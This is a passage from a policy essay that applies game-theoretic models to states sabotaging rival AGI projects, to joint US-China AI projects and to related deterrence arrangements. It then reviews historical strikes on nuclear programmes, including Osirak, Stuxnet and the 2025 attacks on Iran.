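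The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with made-up payoffs, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other holds back and from 0 to 1 if the other sabotages. So both sabotage, and both get 1 instead of 3.

Sabotage doesn't deter anything here, because each country suffers it whether or not it behaves well. MAIM, by contrast, depends on a state being able to avoid sabotage by staying away from dangerous projects. Root's result suggests that, besides cheap and effective sabotage, deterrence requires that states have a reason to hold back when their rival does. MAIM's proponents probably need to say more about what that reason is. Fear of retaliation might be enough, but the arrangement would then depend partly on punishment.

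Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. Fearon explains why this may fail with the example of two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim couldn't retaliate. For the same reason, repetition wouldn't help if AGI allowed one state to permanently eliminate its rival as a competitor.

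Fearon's paper also shows how a first-strike advantage can make peace impossible to enforce. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if its rival does, an advantage of 30 percentage points for going first. If the two states' combined losses from war would be less than 30% of the value of what they are disputing, every settlement leaves at least one of them wanting to attack. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the advantages of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. It would be sensible to interpret Root's result the same way, since two states with vulnerable data centres could each gain by disabling the other's first without being determined to do it.

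In the last version of the model, Root includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to more actors, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. In another model, by contrast, a danger to everyone makes states less careful.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, describes two players who are each deciding when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and in that case the player who deploys first gets its value, *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the first player expects

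π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the player who waits expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* > *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Let *I* = 10, π = 0.5, *D* = 40 and *V* = 40. Going first has an expected payoff of 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and waiting has an expected payoff of −20. A rational player therefore deploys the technology even though it expects to lose from doing so. It deploys whenever *V* is above 20, but its expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above 60. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 80, the region extends from 20 to 100.

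In the paper's nuclear standoff, by contrast, a player who waits expects to survive and gets 0. The smallest prize worth a first strike therefore depends on *D*. It is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is again the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal. A worse disaster makes the attacker more cautious, especially when a strike is less likely to succeed. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 40, the required prize is 60 when π = 0.5 and about 16 when π = 0.9. Doubling *D* raises these to 100 and 20.

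The formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as the formula for when deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff. The two cases differ only in what a player expects if it waits, which is peace in the nuclear case and deployment by its rival in the AGI case. The "suicide region" therefore depends heavily on the assumption that somebody is bound to deploy. If a player thought its restraint would lead its rival to hold back, waiting would be worth 0 and the catastrophe would matter again. The paper acknowledges something close to this, explaining that it models a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

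A player may be even keener to deploy if it thinks its own safety measures are better than its rival's. The paper calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of building a safe AGI. If those chances are 0.6 and 0.4 and *D* = 40, the premium is 8. Such a player has a stronger incentive to race if it takes the catastrophe more seriously. It would presumably also have a stronger incentive to sabotage its rival, though the model doesn't include sabotage.

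Adding that option changes the conclusion. Return to the example with *V* = 40 and *D* = 40, and suppose a player can strike its rival's project at a cost of 5 with an 80% chance of stopping it, and then not deploy anything itself. If the strike fails, the rival deploys. The expected payoff is

−5 − 0.2 × 20 = −9,

which is slightly better than the −10 from deploying first. If *D* doubles to 80, striking has an expected payoff of −13 and deploying first has one of −30. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal once a player can stop its rival from deploying.

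The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the "suicide region" to argue that we should abandon the "comforting delusion" that deterrence will save us. This is a good argument against the hope that fear of a shared catastrophe will stop a race, but it is much weaker against MAIM, in which the developer holds back because it expects its project to fail.

### Models without a strike option

Several other models of the AI race leave out strikes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. When the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of acceleration,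 the countries tend to accelerate, even though both might be better off if they slowed down together. When the risks are larger, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is guaranteed to develop AGI. This simplification is reasonable for studying speed, but it rules out the intended result of a sabotage strike, which is that nobody completes the project, at least temporarily. It also means that a country in the model can only respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too.

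In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If someone loses control of superintelligence, both states lose *C*. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. Pausing is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. The chance of winning also depends on who is ahead and on how uncertain the technology is.

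Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- In "Safe Harmony", both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- In "Subversion", the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with fairly low technological uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust situation. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is less terrible. Higher technological uncertainty also favours a pause, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. With uncertainty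 at 0.2 and *W* still at 1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

These results show that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but they probably understate how stable a pause could be if sabotage worked. Suppose *C* = 1 in the example with equal states, *W* = 1 and low uncertainty. If both states pause, each expects 0.5. A state that secretly races instead expects about 0.57, so the pause isn't stable. Now suppose the other state would notice and strike, with a 20% chance of knocking the cheat out of the race. The cheat's expected payoff falls to about 0.46, which is less than it would get by pausing. The strike would be worth making if it cost less than about 0.19 on the same scale. So even a fairly unreliable strike could make a pause stable, provided that the gain from cheating was small.

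The option to strike can also make things worse. In Subversion, the leading state has no way to attack, so it cannot stop the other state from racing. If it could sabotage the project, it might do so, and the weaker state might race anyway if it thought it would probably survive the attack. Adding strikes to the model would then introduce conflict rather than stability. As in the two-step game, the effect depends on whether *p* is high enough and *c* low enough to deter the other side, or only to make an attack worthwhile.

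The legal commentators Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less optimistic about verification in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They think the civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into states' military and economic secrets.

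Even perfect verification can only reveal that a rival is cheating. If a state can respond only by resuming the race, restraint has to be attractive enough that nobody wants to cheat for a head start. If the state can also disable the rival's project, cheating is less tempting, and restraint can survive a somewhat larger first-mover advantage. But the state would need to be able to strike without starting a war, and its rival would need to believe that it wouldn't strike unless the rival cheated. Models that leave out sabotage may therefore overstate how hard it is to enforce restraint and understate how dangerous it is.

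## How the threat of strikes changes the case for a joint project

The possibility of sabotage makes going alone less attractive for the leader (the state whose developers are ahead), so the leader has more to gain from a deal on a joint project. But it also gives the rival a better alternative to joining, so the rival can demand more in the bargaining.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give the danger of a preventive attack as one reason for the two countries to share AI by merging a top American lab with a top Chinese one. The merged lab would train one base model and adapt it for each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running it about equally. Sharing a finished model costs almost nothing because it only has to be copied. But either state could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and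 Salib want both governments to put their AI investment into the joint lab so that it stays the best in the world, but that only helps if both actually do so.

### The smallest share a rival will accept

Suppose the leader offers its rival a share *s* of the project's value *G*. The reneging risk *r* is the chance that the leader takes over the project or breaks its promise to share, in which case the rival suffers the loss *L*. The rival's three options are then worth:

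- Joining: *q* × *s* × *G* − *r* × *L*
- Tolerating the project: −*q* × *L*
- Striking: −*c* − (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*

The rival joins if that is at least as good as the better of the other two. When striking is the better one, the smallest share it will accept is

*s* = (*rL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*qL*) / (*qG*),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Let *q* = 0.5, *L* = *G* = 100, *c* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, so that joining is worth 50*s* − 30. When *p* = 0.5, striking is worth −35, and the rival would join even without a share of the profits, because membership cuts its risk of domination from 50% to 30%. When *p* = 0.8, striking is worth −20 and the rival needs a share of 0.2 to join. When *p* = 1, it needs a share of 0.4.

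If *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, the rival would need a share of 1.4, which is more than the whole project, so no deal is possible. With *p* = 0.8, the same is true for any *r* above 0.7.

This formula is crude. It subtracts the loss from betrayal even if the project never produces anything, and it counts the rival's share even when the rival is cheated. A stricter version of the payoff from joining is *q* × ((1 − *r*) × *s* × *G* − *r* × *L*). With *r* = 0.3, the required share falls to 0 at *p* = 0.8 and about 0.14 at *p* = 1. But the limit on *r* at *p* = 0.8 is still 0.7 with these numbers, so it remains true that a better strike raises the share needed for a deal and that with enough distrust no share is sufficient.

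### What the leader gains

In the earlier two-step game, building cost the developer 5, and a strike cost it another 5 in damage. We keep those numbers and assume for now that the leader will go ahead with its project if the talks fail. If the talks succeed, the leader bears the whole cost of building and keeps whatever the rival doesn't get.

| Success probability | Rival's payoff without a deal | Smallest share | Leader's payoff without a deal | Leader's payoff with the deal |
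|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | −35 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.8 | −20 | 0.2 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.4 | −10 | 25 |

The threat of a strike makes the leader want to share the project. At *p* = 0.1, the rival would be 20 better off inside the project, but the leader gains nothing by letting it in, so the rival would have to compensate the leader. At *p* = 0.5, the leader gains 30 from the deal, and at *p* = 0.8 or above it gains 35, even though it gives away more of the project.

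But if *p* = 1, the leader would do better to abandon the project after failed talks and get 0 than to go ahead and get −10. If the rival knows this, it can refuse the deal and expect the project to end without a strike. That outcome is worth 0 to the rival, so its smallest acceptable share rises to 0.6. The leader would then get 15, which is still better than 0.

The deal also becomes more fragile. A leader can give the rival at most 90% of the project and still cover its costs. At *p* = 0.8, that share satisfies the rival if *r* is below 0.65 and the rival expects the leader to press on. If the rival expects the leader to give up, *r* has to be below 0.45. This arithmetic partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence has to come before cooperation, since a leader that fears no strike has little reason to share. However, a rival that can already stop the project has less reason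 to accept the risks of joining it.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader could also offer knowledge instead of profits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

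In the model, two states do research in rounds. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might also produce transformative AI, which ends the race with a winner and a loser. New technologies sometimes fail, which harms both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to competing.

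The constant gap gives the leader a reason to keep its word, because a laggard that is still close behind can always resume the race. Cash payments often don't, because the gap widens while the leader pays, until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader can safely stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even earlier, and so on, until neither has a reason to make the deal.

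When transformative AI is valuable enough and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather not share. Lowering the stakes can also make a deal impossible. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the laggard became willing to accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer feared the race enough to offer one.

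The historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. American intelligence had judged several of the countries that objected to it capable of building a bomb within a decade, and these countries insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, which the final treaty promised. So the countries that got the concession were close enough to a bomb to be a threat, but not so close that they preferred to finish one. The case isn't clear-cut, because some scholars deny that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing AI discoveries could likewise help the laggard to race, or to hack the leader.

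Neither state in the model can attack the other. Adding strikes would probably strengthen the case for a joint project most when the gap between the states is large. A laggard three discoveries behind can't credibly threaten to win the race, but if it can still wreck the leader's data centres, the leader again has a reason to share. Strikes help less when the gap is small, because the laggard was already tempted to refuse a joint project and now has another alternative to it.

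Another problem is that the leader keeps the final discovery, so the laggard in effect accepts defeat in exchange for a steady supply of older technology. That might satisfy a state that expects to be somewhat poorer than its rival, but probably not one that expects to be dominated permanently.

### Joining a treaty and cheating on it

A different model is about whether states would keep to limits on AI they had agreed to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers putting a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip. The processor could prove to other states how the chip was being used, or block forbidden uses.

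Aarne and Petrie assume that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one state secretly breaks it, a race follows, and the cheat wins with probability *w*. Winning is worth *U*, but there is a chance *x* that the race ends in catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating therefore pays only if

*U* × (1 − *x*) × *w* > 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *x* = 0.1, the cheat needs a better than 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that good monitoring would make such odds very unlikely, because the other state could respond quickly. But the result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. With *U* = 2, a 56% chance is enough. If *U* = 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is above a third, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. (They give this last threshold as 1/*U*, or two-thirds, but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*.)

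The same inequality can show whether a leader would join a joint project. With *U* = 1.5 and *x* = 0.1, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it stays out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make concessions to bring the leader in. The laggard makes the concessions because it has no way to attack in this model, whereas in the minimum-share calculation the leader gives the rival a share.

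If the laggard could sabotage the leader's project, and sabotage left the leader with nothing, a 10% chance of being stopped would cut the leader's value of racing to 0.97, and it would join the joint project without any concessions. That assumption is too harsh, since a country that lost a data centre would still keep most of what it had. If the leader kept a value of 0.8 after sabotage, the chance of being stopped would have to be about 29% for it to join without concessions. The threat of even a fairly unreliable strike could therefore replace the laggard's concessions, at least when the leader is close to indifferent between racing and joining and a strike wouldn't start a war.

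### Making the promise believable

The reneging risk *r* is the main factor weakening the case for a joint project in these calculations, so it matters whether a leader can reduce it. Patell and Guest model a state that will obtain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival not to attack first. The rival doesn't know whether the state is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive state would gain *V* by using its advantage, and the rival would lose *L*.

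A state facing a possible preventive war cannot show its good intentions by spending a lot of money on something that only a peaceful state would seem to want. Such spending does reveal what a state is like in many other disputes, but here an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding the war. It would willingly spend the same amount, wait until it was dominant and then exploit its rival.

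A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is at least as large as *V*. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country wouldn't much need other countries' goodwill. Patell and Guest also find that a large enough penalty makes the aggressive kind of state keep its promise, but usually doesn't reveal to the rival which kind it is dealing with.

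Even an honest promise can be broken later, because governments change. Let *t* be the chance that a restrained state has become aggressive by the time it is dominant. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if *t* is no greater than *c*/*L*. With *c* = 10 and *L* = 100, the rival attacks if the risk is above 10%. The minimum-share formula gives the same limit for *r* when *s* = 0 and *p* = 1. The share matters because it raises the risk that the rival will tolerate. With *p* = 1, a share of 0.4 raises it from 10% to 30%.

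Patell and Guest suggest, more speculatively, that the United States could place something valuable in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. AI chips are a good candidate. The United States could keep them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States reneged. The right amount is hard to set, though, because a fortune by today's standards might be trivial for a country with much better AI. Such a country might also be able to take its property back by force.

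There are some grounds for optimism, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse it. Each doubt reduces the reassurance they need. If they expect to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

A leader can also give up some control. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, such as money or monitored access to models, from sharing power, such as a say in how the most advanced models are used. If the United States offered China only benefits in return for stopping its development of very advanced AI, China might worry that the United States would later keep the technology for itself, and might attack American data centres to prevent that.

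In the minimum-share formula, giving the rival more of the benefits raises *s*, and giving it more power lowers *r*. With the numbers used so far, cutting *r* by 0.1 is worth as much to the rival as raising *s* by 0.2. A leader that mainly wants the profits should therefore prefer to share control, while one that wants to dominate will prefer to share profits. The rival might infer the leader's aims from which of the two it offers.

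The rival can protect itself by moving in stages. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This works for the same reason as Stafford and Trager's constant gap, and both fail when the leader is too far ahead for a restart to matter.

### Ownership as a deterrent

A rival may also hesitate to attack a project that it partly owns. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including the governments of rival powers. Any one country's holding might be capped at around 20%. One argument for the proposal is that rivals could invest in the project instead of resorting to "desperate acts of sabotage".

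How much deterrence would a 20% stake buy? With *q* = 0.5 and *G* = 100, the stake is worth 10, and a successful strike would destroy it. If the owner fears domination as much as it did before, striking is worthwhile when

*p* × 50 > 10 + *p* × 10,

which means *p* > 0.25. Without the stake, the threshold was 0.2, so owning a fifth of the project makes very little difference. At *p* = 0.8, the stake would have to be 75% to prevent a strike.

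Ownership is better at deterring a state whose fear is milder. If *L* is 30 instead of 100, a state with *p* = 0.8 would still strike a project in which it had no stake, since 0.8 × 15 = 12 is more than the strike's cost of 10. With a 20% stake it wouldn't, because the strike would also destroy 8 of its own wealth. So shares may deter a state that fears being left behind, but probably not one that fears for its survival.

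Shareholders would also have votes, which might reduce the fear itself. But this has limits, several of which Bostrom acknowledges. The host government could still stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, so foreign owners might receive dividends from technology they weren't allowed to use. Rivals would probably continue their own projects even if they expected the United States to respect their property. Bostrom claims only that investment might make those projects less urgent, and that rivals would have even stronger reasons to race against a purely American project.

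Part-owners who aren't rivals could also deter an attack, because attacking the project would hurt several countries at once. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders might threaten war, or cut off supplies for making chips, to get access to a leading project's models. A consortium of governments would be harder to bully because it would have more military and economic power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project roughly like this, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

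China isn't among those founders. For China, such a project would raise *c*, but it could also raise *L*, since a whole alliance would now be ahead. Suppose the alliance raises *c* from 10 to 30. If *L* stays at 100, the success probability China needs to justify a strike rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If *L* increases to 150, the required probability rises only to 0.4.

Foreign involvement doesn't protect a data centre from a country that has no stake in it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. This is evidence against the idea that American companies can make their computers safer by putting them abroad, but not much evidence against Bostrom's proposal, which would give rivals a stake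 in the project.

### How a joint project changes its own vulnerability

A joint project gives each partner new ways to sabotage it. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with authorised access to an AI data centre could damage its network equipment or sabotage its software. A state whose engineers work on a joint project therefore has a higher probability of successful sabotage, *p*, than it had as an outsider.

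Suppose that inside access raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.9. The partner's smallest acceptable share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so a partner that joined for 0.2 now has a reason to break the deal. But access may also help the partner notice a takeover and resist it. If *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 at the same time, the smallest acceptable share drops to 0.1. With these numbers, inside access stabilises the deal if it lowers *r* by more than half as much as it raises *p*. Access would probably make the deal less stable if engineers could see everything but had no authority to stop anything.

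The minimum-share formula assumes that a failed strike leaves the rival outside the project. But a partner that secretly tries to sabotage a training run and fails may not get caught, in which case it stays in the project and keeps its share. At *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3, this raises the share needed to keep it loyal from 0.2 to 0.35. A state might therefore willingly join a project that it would later want to sabotage.

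The location of the computers matters too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that protecting a national project from spies would probably require extreme centralisation, which would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack. Bostrom would instead spread the data centres over several countries, partly so that the hosts could seize them if the United States reneged. This makes the project harder to destroy in one attack and gives the hosts some protection against betrayal, so it lowers both *p* and *r*. However, it also exposes the project to attack by the hosts' enemies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises this problem with American plans for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which would put strategically important computers in a volatile region. A host might also seize the chips even if nobody had broken a promise.

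A joint off-switch is the extreme case, because it gives a partner a "strike" with *p* close to 1 and *c* close to 0. If *r* stayed at 0.3, the partner would need a share of 0.6 to leave the switch alone. But the switch is also a good defence against a takeover, and if it cut *r* to 0.05, the partner would need a share of only 0.1. An off-switch therefore stabilises a joint project only if the leader can't get around it. Otherwise, it makes things worse.

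Those who control the switch could also abuse it. Aarne and Petrie consider chips whose operating rules expire unless a group of states keeps approving them. If every state has to agree, any one of them can coerce the others by threatening to let all the chips shut down. This would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running. If a majority is enough, two states out of three can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, so that advanced research could continue only with every major power's consent, while chips that only run existing AI systems would follow separate rules. Bostrom suggests a similar mechanism, in which a set number of keyholders would have to act together to disable critical hardware.

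Most of these safeguards weaken as the project succeeds. The leader may eventually have enough chips at home to do without the ones abroad, or AI good enough to replace its partner's engineers. A partner that sees this coming has a reason to strike while it still can, which is Powell's commitment problem inside a joint project. With *p* = 0.8 and a share of 0.2, the partner breaks the deal once *r* rises above 0.3. With a share of 0.5, it stays until *r* reaches 0.45. A leader that wanted the deal to last would therefore have to give its partner a larger share as its own position improved, even though its need to share would be falling.

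## What past strikes on weapons programmes achieved

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from getting ahead. The closest real-world evidence on the success probability *p* and the strike cost *c* comes from attacks on nuclear weapons programmes. Attackers have often destroyed the facility they targeted but have had much less success in stopping the wider programme.

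### The statistical record

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. It counts an attack if a government used force against facilities linked to a weapons programme in order to delay a bomb.

Extending the period to 2007 gives only 16 attacks, most of them during ongoing wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts two peacetime strikes since 1941: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

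Countries were much more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they had a history of violent conflict with the target or if the target was authoritarian. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built a bomb or considered it. According to FORRT's atlas of replications, other researchers reran the original data and code from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This rules out a computational error, but there were so few attacks that a handful of doubtful cases could still change the result.

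In a working paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) disputed the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But *c* may matter more than this suggests, because their data include strikes that leaders seriously considered and then dropped. If a government plans an attack because it feels threatened and cancels it because of *c*, counting the case as a real attack will hide the effect of *c*while still making the threat look important.

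The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann reports that in Iraq in 1991, many American bombs missed and some facilities survived because the United States didn't know about them. Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy*, thinks the coalition did destroy the sites it knew about, but inspectors later discovered a huge weapons infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed completely.

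A series of attacks can have a much higher *p* than a single attack, as long as the attacker can keep trying. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which they believed was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. A British commando raid failed in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in 1944.

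Counting only attacks on facilities also leaves out many attacks on people. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* presents a dataset covering 1942 to 2023 in which assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes.

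### Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, known as Osirak, which Israel feared would make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli agents damaged its cores with explosives in France in 1979, and Iranian jets slightly damaged the site in 1980. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had ever operated, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in an attack that lasted less than two minutes. Eight of the 16 bombs hit the facility, according to The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*.

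Israel suffered few consequences from the raid. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer but no Israelis, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to respond. The UN Security Council denounced the attack. Papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* collection show that President Reagan approved a strategy of condemning Israel harshly while limiting its punishment.

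It is much less clear what Israel gained. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later said the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. But Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor probably wouldn't have led to a bomb anyway. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce each year were about 1 kg (the CIA), 2 kg (Iraq), 4 kg (France) and 8 kg (Israel). Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, which would have taken five years to produce on the CIA's estimate but less than eight months on Israel's.

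Iraq would also have had to cheat in front of French technicians and international inspectors. Reiter says that getting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods. It would also have used so much fuel that France would have noticed and stopped supplying more.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret bomb. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it built new facilities elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraq how to disguise and disperse them.

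The best case for the 1981 Osirak raid, which Reiter attributes to Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a change so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route, and that Iraqi scientists hadn't solved the weapon design problems they would have faced with either material.

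In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the 1981 attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb before the attack, since Saddam had ordered his scientists to build one in 1979. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Saddam wanted a bomb before the attack but hadn't yet given anyone the staff and money to make one.

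The raid probably made Iraq more dangerous by 1991 than it would otherwise have been. Iraq's failure to finish a weapon isn't strong evidence against this, because poor management and bad technical choices caused much of the delay. The Independent (2021) describes an early classified State Department assessment that the attack had set Iraq back temporarily but might have done more harm than good.

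This possibility is missing from the basic condition for a strike, which assumes that a failed strike leaves the rival's chance of success at *q*. Suppose it changes to *q*′ because the attack makes the rival more determined. Striking then pays only if

*qL* − (1 − *p*)*q*′*L* > *c*.

Suppose a low-effort programme has *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 100, and a strike has *p* = 0.5. If *q* doesn't change, the strike cuts the expected loss from 20 to 10. If *q* rises to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 25, so the attacker is worse off even if the strike costs nothing. A strike can do less to intensify a programme that is already going at full speed. If *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the same strike cuts the expected loss from 80 to 45.

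The strikes that delayed a bomb came well before one was imminent. At that stage, the whole programme may be in one building, but the government may not yet have decided how badly it wants the weapon. The legal case for attacking is also weakest then. A policy brief from the Belfer Center warns against assuming that attacking a suspicious research reactor will have the same effect as attacking a country that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

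### Stuxnet

The computer worm Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. It made them spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow enrichment without starting a war.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. American officials privately thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken machines and enrichment soon recovered.

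Losing 11% of its centrifuges should reduce Iran's output by about 11% until it replaces them, which is a small setback. But Iran also spent time looking for faults that weren't there, and its engineers may have become slower to trust their instruments. Those losses are hard to measure from outside, so the share of centrifuges destroyed is an incomplete measure of the setback.

The sabotage didn't start a war, but the worm spread beyond Natanz, security companies worked out how it functioned, and Iran put more effort into its own cyber forces. Many analysts regard later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks as retaliation. Still, with *qL* = 50 and *c* = 2, such an operation is worth trying if it has more than a 4% chance of working. Stuxnet is decent evidence that covert sabotage can have a low *c*, but weak evidence that it can stop a determined state.

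### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes were meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

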